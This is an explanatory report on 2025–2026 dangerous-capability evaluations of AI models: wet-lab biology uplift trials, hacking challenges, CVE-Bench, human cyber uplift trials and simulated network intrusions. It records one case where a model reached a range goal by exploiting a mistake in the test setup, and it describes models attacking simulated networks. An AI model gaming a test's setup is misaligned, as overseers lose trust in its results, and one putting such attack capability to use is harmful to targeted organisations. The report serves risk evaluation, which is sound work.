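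The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot, because they revealed two problems that no written benchmark would have shown. An earlier version of ChatGPT that took video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 with text seemed to fix this, but people then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

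In December 2025 OpenAI published *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, a study it ran with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 suggested changes to a routine, harmless method for copying DNA, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to suggest more changes. The final version of the method gave 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA.

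The 79-fold figure measures the efficiency of one procedure, so it cannot be compared with Active Site's 1.42. No novices took part, and no group of scientists tried to improve the method without GPT-5. A skilled biologist given the same number of experiments might also have improved it a lot. Most of the gain came from one simple change. OpenAI found that many of the most promising suggestions for the other stage looked weaker when the scientists retested them.

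Still, the study shows that a 2025 model could give original laboratory advice that was useful when trained people carried it out. The method belongs to the same general area as DNA assembly, the one task on which Active Site's novices did worse with models. The contrast suggests the user's skill matters a lot, although the models and tasks also differed.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Active Site's researchers concluded that strong benchmark scores may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory, where a novice has to notice what went wrong, describe it, judge the model's answer and then do the work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices received ready-made questions, and models more than tripled their accuracy. Much of that benefit apparently disappears during the extra steps in a laboratory.

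Inexperience may not be the whole explanation. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Hall reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found working researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

In November 2026 four researchers from SecureBio and RAND, including Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the chats and notebooks of Active Site's participants. They found that many people had failed because of bad advice. This is evidence against the explanation that skeptics of the danger give for Active Site's result, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge models can't supply.

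Their main example is the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them. This step required no manual skill. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that in their last attempt 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, although many people had requested several pieces and only some of those were right. That count made it look as if most people had failed at the bench.

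The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Manual skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed, but it still mattered, since more than half of the people who had the right pieces and method failed.

If better advice had led all 60 people to make that choice correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32%, or 1.8 times the internet-only group's 18%. This rough estimate is probably generous, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the lab work. Correcting the models' most obvious mistake could therefore have turned a slight disadvantage into a real but not enormous benefit. Better advice on the lab work might have increased that benefit.

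Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team had identified and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. They seem right about the direction of change, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. The result is still evidence about 2025, since giving bad advice is one way a model can fail to help.

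SecureBio has also argued that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues distinguish basic laboratory skills from expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that thousands of students learn them every year.

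Active Site's results support part of this. Most of the internet-only group learned to measure small volumes accurately, and 55% learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But Active Site's participants had no teachers, unlike most of the students Jia and colleagues mention. After eight weeks, only about one in 17 had completed all three core tasks. Combining basic skills into a working project may be hard even when each skill is easy to learn separately.

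Other critics say Active Site tested the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree and some laboratory experience can ask a model better questions and spot bad answers, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that the model could provide. These people would probably benefit from a new model before novices do, so a trial with novices could give a late warning. Past attackers also fit this description. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a government biodefense researcher.

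There are far more novices than experts, however, so even a small chance of success for each novice could matter. Active Site tested roughly the right group for judging whether the 2025 models had crossed the High and ASL-3 thresholds. Its trial is less suited to judging the total danger from the models because it left out the people whom OpenAI's red-teamers thought would benefit most.

No public trial appears to have compared experienced people working at the bench with and without a model. Anthropic's trials with trained biologists went only as far as written protocols. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark, published in November 2026, of 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, but it tests models without human users.

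No one appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models. After seeing the first result, the forecasters predicted that about 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in such a repeat, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since most forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures began with wrong advice.

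## Hacking challenges and exploit tasks

Tests of hacking ability are much cheaper and quicker than a laboratory trial like Active Site's. A program checks the results, and the developer can repeat the tests for every new model.

The 2025 evidence on cyber includes many more comparisons between successive models than the evidence on biology does, and some show very fast improvement. But most of the tests were puzzles, and the year's best-known result, a rise from 27% to 76% in just over three months, is harder to interpret than it looks.

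### How a capture-the-flag challenge works

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the designer hides a string of characters, called the flag, that a solver can reach only by exploiting a weakness in some software. A challenge might involve a faulty web application, badly implemented encryption, or a program whose workings the solver has to reconstruct. Students and professionals solve these challenges in competitions, and AI developers took many of their test questions from past competitions.

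Scoring a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge requires no judgment, because a program checks whether the submitted string matches the flag. A model is unlikely to guess a flag, so a match is good evidence that it solved the challenge. CTF scores also can't change because of a revised rubric, which is what happened to one of Anthropic's uplift figures in biology.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges leave out most of a real attack, so a model could excel at them and still be bad at the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that CTFs cover only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". The designer guarantees an exploitable weakness, and nobody is defending the system. A real attacker also has to choose a target, perhaps deceive its staff, adapt when defenders respond, and turn access into money or damage.

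Competitors in public hacking competitions often publish their solutions, which may then end up in a model's training text. A later model may have been trained on more of these solutions than an earlier one, so its score could rise without any gain in skill. OpenAI used public challenges. Anthropic used some as well, but added its own, which it developed with outside experts to be harder and closer to real attacks.

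### Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave its models a code editor, a terminal and standard security tools, and counted a challenge as solved if the model found the flag at least once in 30 attempts. It rated difficulty on a ten-point scale called SOLVE. By very rough estimates, an easy challenge takes one person less than an hour and a half, a medium one up to four hours, and a hard one much longer.

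The first three columns of scores below are for Claude Opus 4. The bottom row adds up Anthropic's category scores.

| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard | Opus 4, total | Sonnet 4, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure programs on a remote server | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
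| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | None in set | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All five | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 31 of 58 | 25 of 58 |

Anthropic also reported results on Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four competitions, so that outsiders could compare its models with other companies'. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of the 39 challenges Anthropic ran. Anthropic had already counted these results in its category scores, so they aren't additional evidence. Since the two models tied on Cybench, Opus 4's lead in the table probably came mostly from the challenges that Anthropic developed with its partners.

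Allowing 30 attempts makes failures informative. If a model had a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it would fail all 30 attempts only about 4% of the time. Opus 4's failures on 11 hard challenges therefore suggest that it could rarely, if ever, solve them. The successes are less informative, because a model that found the flag once in 30 attempts gets the same credit as one that found it every time.

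This suits a rule-out test, and Anthropic described the challenges involving insecure programs on a remote server as effective ones. It reasoned that a model without those skills is unlikely to carry out an operation alone or to help an expert much. Opus 4 solved five of the nine, so it had some of the skills. Anthropic didn't say how many a model would have to solve to cause concern. Most of its biological tests had such thresholds, though some were poorly chosen.

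Anthropic treated the network challenges, along with tests on larger simulated networks, as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. It reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time. This shows that the ability had appeared, but the category had only four challenges, too few to show much about how far the ability extended.

The web challenges concern smaller crimes. Anthropic noted that attackers of web applications can often test their methods in private and lose little by failing, so a model could be useful even with a moderate success rate. It estimated the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and warned that models able to automate unsophisticated attacks could greatly increase their number. The perfect score on easy web challenges is the most worrying result in the table for that scenario. The failures on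 hard challenges are little reassurance, because unsophisticated attacks don't require those skills.

### From 27% to 76%

OpenAI's test set in August contained more than 100 public challenges, which an in-house expert sorted into high school, collegiate and professional levels. At the upper two levels, a solution had to combine at least two steps and couldn't come straight from a textbook.

In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5 did no better than the models before it. Among the models it compared, o3, released in April, scored highest on the professional challenges, and ChatGPT agent scored highest on the collegiate ones. Later models scored much higher. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes three successive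 jumps on the professional challenges, beginning with GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in December.

The professional scores available to forecasters in August showed no progress since April. The steep trend that OpenAI cited in December was only a few months old.

The scores also depend on the number of attempts. By the pass@k formula, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has these chances of solving a challenge in OpenAI's 12 attempts and in Anthropic's 30:

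1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

A model that failed nine times out of ten on every challenge could therefore score 72% under OpenAI's rule and 96% under Anthropic's.

A model's score could rise from 27% to 76% even if the model still failed most attempts. If every challenge were equally hard, those scores would imply success rates of about 2.6% and 11% per attempt, a fourfold improvement. At the other extreme, a model scoring 76% might solve that share of the challenges every time and the rest never. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the headline scores don't show where.

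OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means that it picked the best 12 runs for each challenge, the score is effectively a pass@16, and a model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on a single run would score about 81%. OpenAI described the same procedure in August and November, so this can't explain the rise.

OpenAI's replacement of the challenge set can't explain the difference between the two scores either, unless OpenAI changed the set again without saying so. Both scores came after the July replacement, which brought in more recent challenges, rebalanced the difficulty levels and removed trivial tasks. Because of that change, scores published before July don't belong on the same trend line as later ones.

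How long the models could work is a more serious complication. Hacking tools produce long logs that quickly fill a model's context window. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to condense its work when this happens and continue in a new window, a process it calls compaction. The company credited much of the improvement to this ability to keep working. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned that models working longer on their own could make brute-force attacks easier.

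Compaction is a real capability that would help anyone misusing the model, but it improves persistence more than knowledge of security. In August, someone could have written software that summarized GPT-5's progress and restarted it, and might have scored above 27%. If so, the models improved less than the rise in scores suggests, and an attacker could already do more in August than GPT-5's score indicated.

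Compaction doesn't explain the whole increase, because the first of the three jumps came with GPT-5-Codex, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model that OpenAI trained to use compaction. Specialization probably contributed too. The 27% belongs to a general-purpose model and the 76% to one built for programming, so the comparison mixes progress over time with a difference between two kinds of product.

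### Flaws in real web applications

CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, is closer to real hacking. It is named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog that numbers known software flaws. Each of the benchmark's 40 tasks requires a model to find and exploit a real flaw in a copy of a web application, such as an online shop or a content-management system. OpenAI had trouble setting up six of the tasks and ran the other 34.

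OpenAI chose the harder of two versions, in which the model isn't told what the flaw is. It also withheld the application's source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. The flaws were already known, however, so descriptions of some may have appeared in a model's training data.

VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% in December, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a close second. These scores are more impressive than similar scores on CTFs because they measure pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

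OpenAI made that choice partly because repeated attempts could alert defenders. Its experts also considered the flaws relatively straightforward, so it wanted to learn whether a model could exploit them consistently and cheaply. The choice has a practical advantage too, because with 12 attempts per task the best models would probably have scored close to 100%, and the test could no longer have distinguished between them.

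OpenAI decided that neither model was consistent enough for High, because even occasional mistakes are "incompatible with the type of scaled cyber operations" it had in mind. If an operation required ten successes in a row and the model had an independent 87% chance of success at each step, it would complete the operation about 25% of the time (0.87^10).

This reasoning works for a long operation against one well-defended target. It is much less convincing for attacks on many separate websites, because a criminal might not mind failing on 13% of them. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which doesn't obviously require near-perfect consistency.

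OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on CVE-Bench and was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three main cyber tests. The December model had missed the CVE-Bench threshold with 87%, so if the threshold hadn't changed, it was above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so the two models were only about three successful runs apart out of 102. A repeat of the test could easily have reversed their order.

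The companies also disagree about how much flaws in web applications matter. OpenAI considers them less relevant to serious operations than flaws in operating systems, and treats CVE-Bench as a limited measure of overall risk. Anthropic calls web applications the largest attack surface for cybercrime at scale. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI is mainly describing severe attacks and Anthropic is mainly describing common ones.

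### Irregular's conflicting results

The security firm Irregular, called Pattern Labs in August, tested several of the same models on its own challenges, and its November results conflict with OpenAI's.

| Difficulty | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, as compared in November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 8 of 14 | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
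| Hard | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's abilities similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker. It concluded that the newer model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and that the model's results didn't suggest it could automate operations against reasonably hardened targets. Irregular had said much the same about GPT-5 in August.

One hard challenge out of six is too little to show that GPT-5 was better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the newer model's lack of a large lead still needs explaining. On OpenAI's CTFs, the rise from 27% to 76% is equivalent to solving two-thirds of the challenges that GPT-5 had missed. On Irregular's 41 challenges, GPT-5 solved 29 and missed 12. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved the same 29 and two-thirds of the other 12, its total would have been 37. It solved 26.

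OpenAI attributes the discrepancy at least partly to compaction, which Irregular hadn't had time to use fully. The next round of tests supports this explanation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex compaction and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. In August it had allowed GPT-5 only 50. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 79% of runs on network challenges and 80% on challenges about finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 37% and 41%, even though its test included easy challenges and the December test of GPT-5.2-Codex didn't.

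Both the model and the setup had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the doubling. But OpenAI described the newer model's gain on CVE-Bench as only incremental, which suggests that the longer runs explain much of the doubling. Irregular's published comparisons don't include a rerun of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the longer limits, which would have been a cleaner test.

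If the explanation is right, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as good at hacking as GPT-5 when compaction gave it little help, but compaction let it solve many more problems. OpenAI's November result is then the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, and Irregular's result from the same month indicates that not all of the rise came from greater skill.

Compaction can't explain a later conflict, however. In February 2026 Irregular compared GPT-5.3-Codex with two earlier models.

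| Model | Network challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 100% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber, yet it did worse on both kinds of challenge than GPT-5.2-thinking, a general-purpose model below that level. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool but ran GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex in its own software, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.2-Codex also scored 11 points lower on network challenges than it had in December. Differences of about ten points on these tests probably mean little, even when the same firm runs them.

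Irregular also recorded that, in December, GPT-5.2-Codex used an average of $5.90 of computing for each success at finding and exploiting a flaw, and $32.80 for each success on a network challenge. At an 80% success rate, $5.90 per success is roughly $5 per attempt, so even 30 attempts would cost about $150. Cost is therefore a weak objection to counting the best of many attempts, at least for puzzles like these.

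### Trials with people

All these tests measured models working alone, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported a cyber uplift trial in the 2025 results described above. That was defensible under OpenAI's written threshold, which concerns automation. But in its December post, OpenAI said High also covers models that could "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy" intrusions. Whether a model provides that kind of help depends on the people using it as well as on the model itself.

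Researchers outside the AI developers ran the main trial, which, like Active Site's, appeared too late to inform the 2025 decisions. In research for the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people of varying skill to attempt three sequences of linked challenges with or without AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the models included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

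Differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest sequence, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI, so there was little chance of detecting a benefit, as in Active Site's trial.

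AI helped novices most with the first questions in a sequence. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but helped them less with later tasks. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences weren't significant either.

Safeguards also led the models to refuse a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help that people could get from models with safeguards on, which is less than the models could have given without them.

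Taken alone, these results resemble the evidence from biology, in that models scored well but gave their users little measurable benefit. However, a later test of the same challenges has no parallel in biology. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using two models from the Claude 4.6 generation, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding.

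Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now do what the trial's participants could not. They didn't test this with novices, but it seems likely, since they contributed so little themselves. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on progress that a different model had left behind, which slightly weakens the speed and cost figures.

The follow-up used newer models and also let them act instead of only giving advice. It would be useful to know how the 2025 models would have done with the same freedom to act. In the study of novices on computer-based biology tasks, people using models often scored lower than the best models did alone, so some of the missing uplift in Aguirre and colleagues' trial may also be due to participants not getting or using all the help the chatbot could give.

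When a model can do a computer task alone, the user's skill hardly matters, and an uplift trial that found little benefit can become outdated within months. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so a high score for a model working alone leaves much more unknown.

There is little other evidence on how much AI helps people with these tasks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines novices' work on competition challenges with and without an AI tool, but it centers on one main participant and so can't give a useful estimate of uplift. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a much larger comparison, from a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. The 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight completed significantly more challenges than the 958 teams without AI. But teams apparently weren't assigned to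 the two groups at random, and those using AI agents may already have been more skilled or more committed.

### Where the tests stood in 2026

By early 2026 the older tests were close to their limits. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI's professional CTFs, and the two were nearly level on CVE-Bench. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it had passed every threshold, but acknowledged that it couldn't be certain the model had the capabilities in question. By then OpenAI was reasoning about cyber much as it had about biology the previous summer. Neither Codex model solved anything on a harder Irregular test that requires planning over many stages.

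Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges could still show differences between models in spring 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Mythos Preview on a range of these challenges in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

Developers have also moved to newer tests of how well models find and exploit software flaws. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized version that OpenAI offers only to verified defenders.

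| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% |

Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, between the two OpenAI models. CyberGym may soon be saturated, as the professional CTFs already are, while scores on ExploitGym are still well below the maximum.

Sperisen and colleagues think harder puzzles won't be enough and that future tests need people actively defending the systems under attack. Such tests would be more realistic, but also more complex and expensive. The results would depend partly on the defenders' skill, so cyber tests would lose some of their advantage over biology tests in cost and ease of comparison.

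## Simulated network intrusions

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out an intrusion from start to finish. It usually has no defenders, but it includes much more of a real attack than a capture-the-flag puzzle does. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber is partly about automating whole operations, so a range comes closer to testing that threshold than any written biology test comes to testing the biology threshold.

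GPT-5 solved no scenarios on OpenAI's range in August 2025, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved six of eight in November. These results were good evidence that models would soon be able to break into small, weakly defended networks, and one did so in a British government test in April 2026. They were much weaker evidence about well-secured networks, because OpenAI's range did not simulate them.

### What a range adds to a puzzle

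OpenAI says a model on its range must plan its own way to a broad goal, exploit weaknesses of the kinds found in real systems, and link those steps together. One scenario, Online Retailer, imitates the network of a small online shop. The network has two computers, a web server, a server for building software, and a cloud storage container with sensitive data. The model starts with access to one computer and has to get the data.

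Each step might be an easy puzzle on its own, but the full intrusion is harder because the model has to identify what it found on one machine that is useful on another, keep track of it, and try another route when the first one fails. In a typical puzzle, the solver already knows which program contains the weakness.

The UK AI Security Institute had decided that puzzles were not enough before most of the 2025 results came out. In a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described the institute's move from adapting public challenges to building its own ranges. Unlike the puzzles, these were to have a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

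Ranges take more work to build than capture-the-flag challenges, so there are far fewer of them. In July 2025, OpenAI had more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges but only two range scenarios. A single success or failure on a range can therefore change the overall conclusion.

### OpenAI's range in July and August

OpenAI introduced its cyber range in April 2025 with two scenarios, Online Retailer and the smaller Privilege Escalation, and used both again in July to test ChatGPT agent. Privilege Escalation had only two machines, and OpenAI considered it closer to a puzzle than to a real network.

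OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help. At the first level, the model got only the goal and a key to the first machine. At the second, it also got a rough plan, and at the third, it got part of the code for a solution. No model solved either scenario at the first two levels. At the third, ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all solved both with high accuracy.

Even with a plan, the models couldn't complete the intrusion, so their main difficulty was more than a lack of planning. They could complete it once someone had written some of the code. A skilled attacker might already have found this useful, but it was far from an automated operation.

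OpenAI also recorded which milestones the models reached. Without help on Online Retailer, they found the important servers but rarely got further. With hints, they made more progress but still fell well short of the goal. The milestones were only a rough guide, since some were hard to detect and a model could reach at least one by guessing. Still, unlike a score of zero, they showed that the models were failing early in the attack.

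In August OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios and dropped the version with solution code because it had become too easy. GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the five unaided, though with hints it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. Its results alone would have suggested that there was still no progress, but a smaller model did better.

That model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved the simplest scenario twice in 30 attempts without help. With hints, it solved that scenario consistently and three others at least sometimes, including Online Retailer, which no model had previously solved with hints. OpenAI thought it probably did better than gpt-5-thinking because gpt-5-thinking usually stopped working sooner. This was an early sign that persistence could matter more than general ability on a cyber range. Three months later, OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's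 improvement to longer working time.

### Six of eight in November

The November table lists nine scenarios, but OpenAI had removed one from the set and reported no results for it. Of the other eight, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six, partly passed one and failed one. The one it failed combined two earlier scenarios and gave the model only an unstable connection to its target.

In the scenario graded a partial pass, the model reached the goal partly by exploiting a mistake OpenAI had made in setting up the network. The lower grade makes sense if the aim is to test particular skills. But a real intruder would also exploit such a mistake, and if reaching the goal is what counts, the model succeeded in seven of eight scenarios.

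| | July | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Scenarios run | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Attempts at each | 30 or 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Main score | Pass@12 | Pass@12 | Pass or fail |
| Extra help also tested | Hints; partial code | Hints | None reported |
| Solved without help | 0 | 0 | 6, plus one partial pass |

The bottom row isn't a clean trend, because OpenAI kept changing the test. The number of attempts alone can change a result. ChatGPT agent failed the simplest scenario in all 16 attempts in July, then solved it once in 30 attempts when OpenAI reran it for the August card. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the new result doesn't suggest that the model had changed.

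The November scoring also hides how reliable a model is. OpenAI marked each scenario as a pass or a fail "given 16 trials", which presumably means that one success was enough. If gpt-5-thinking-mini's true success rate on the simplest scenario was two in 30, its chance of earning a pass under the November rule would have been

1 − (28/30)^16 ≈ 67%

A model that passes could therefore fail more than nine times out of ten or never fail. The difference matters for High because OpenAI argued that large-scale operations require consistency.

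The best comparison uses the four scenarios that OpenAI reported for every model in November. OpenAI lists no passes for GPT-5, two for GPT-5-Codex, one for GPT-5.1 and all four for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt, and 16 attempts at each scenario, would pass all four less than 1% of the time. GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 differ by only one scenario, which could easily be luck.

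Irregular's results showed the opposite trend. On its own network challenges, GPT-5 averaged 49% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged 37% in November, though Irregular had changed some of the challenges and hadn't had time to make full use of compaction. Its August tests also suggest that GPT-5's zero on the range did not reflect a complete inability to work across machines. On a four-machine challenge that o3 had failed, GPT-5 abandoned a direct approach, investigated the network and found a route that worked.

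So the improvement on OpenAI's range was probably real, but much of it may have come from letting a model work for longer, as with the puzzles. The zero scores in August therefore probably made the models look further from success than they were.

### What OpenAI's range left out

OpenAI acknowledged that the range was not a hardened target, because it had no defenses or monitoring that might detect the model and interrupt it. The range also lacked the old files, forgotten accounts and other distractions that build up in a network over years of use, which made the best route easier to find. The designers had also made sure that a route existed.

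Because of these limits, the range can only help rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. In August the failures were decent evidence that OpenAI's models could not automate an operation against a hardened target, since they couldn't do it against an easy one. By November the results were much weaker evidence of this. Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model had crossed the threshold, because the threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and the range had none. OpenAI's internal safety group responded by recommending harder cyber tests.

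### Anthropic's larger networks

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three network ranges with 25 to 50 machines each, compared with a handful in Online Retailer. The models worked through Incalmo, a harness built by security experts. A model chooses a general action, and Incalmo turns it into detailed commands.

OpenAI gave its models standard hacking tools and a way to run commands, so the models had to get the details right themselves. With Incalmo, software written by experts handles many of the details, and the test mainly measures whether the model can plan and coordinate an attack across a large network. A success would show what a model can do for someone who has such software, but not that the model could manage alone or that a novice could get the same result from a chatbot.

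Incalmo gives a model expert software to carry out its decisions. A model that can't complete an intrusion with this help is unlikely to complete one without it, so failures with Incalmo should be more informative. Anthropic's test was therefore well designed to rule out a dangerous capability.

The results are harder for outsiders to interpret because Anthropic did not say publicly what level of performance on the ranges would have changed its verdict on the models. OpenAI's November results omitted similar information, but they did show which scenarios the model had passed.

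### The UK institute's ranges in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 became the second soon afterward. A newer version of Mythos Preview then did better and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

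| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Mythos figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news article that reports three GPT-5.5 completions of The Last Ones rather than two. The difference hardly matters, because two and three successes in ten attempts are practically the same result. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be partly luck.

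The arithmetic of long attacks helps explain why models seemed to go so quickly from never finishing to finishing fairly often. If a model must complete 32 steps in a row, and has the same independent chance of success at each, its chance of completing them all is

0.90^32 ≈ 3% at 90% per step

0.95^32 ≈ 19% at 95% per step

0.99^32 ≈ 72% at 99% per step

On these assumptions, three completions in ten correspond to about 96% reliability per step, and six in ten to about 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But they show how a small gain in reliability can produce a large gain in completed attacks, and why a model that fails every run may be close to succeeding.

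According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had gained access to the network. The range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

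OpenAI had named the same omissions in November 2025. The Last Ones was a longer test than most of the 2025 scenarios, but it left the same question unanswered.

### Zero Energy

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defense. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers analyzed the likely threats and had the design reviewed for security. Most importantly, they did not plant a route for the model to find.

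Most earlier tests were guaranteed to have a solution. To break into Zero Energy, a model had to find a way in that the designers did not know about. This removed one of the biggest differences between a cyber range and a real target.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

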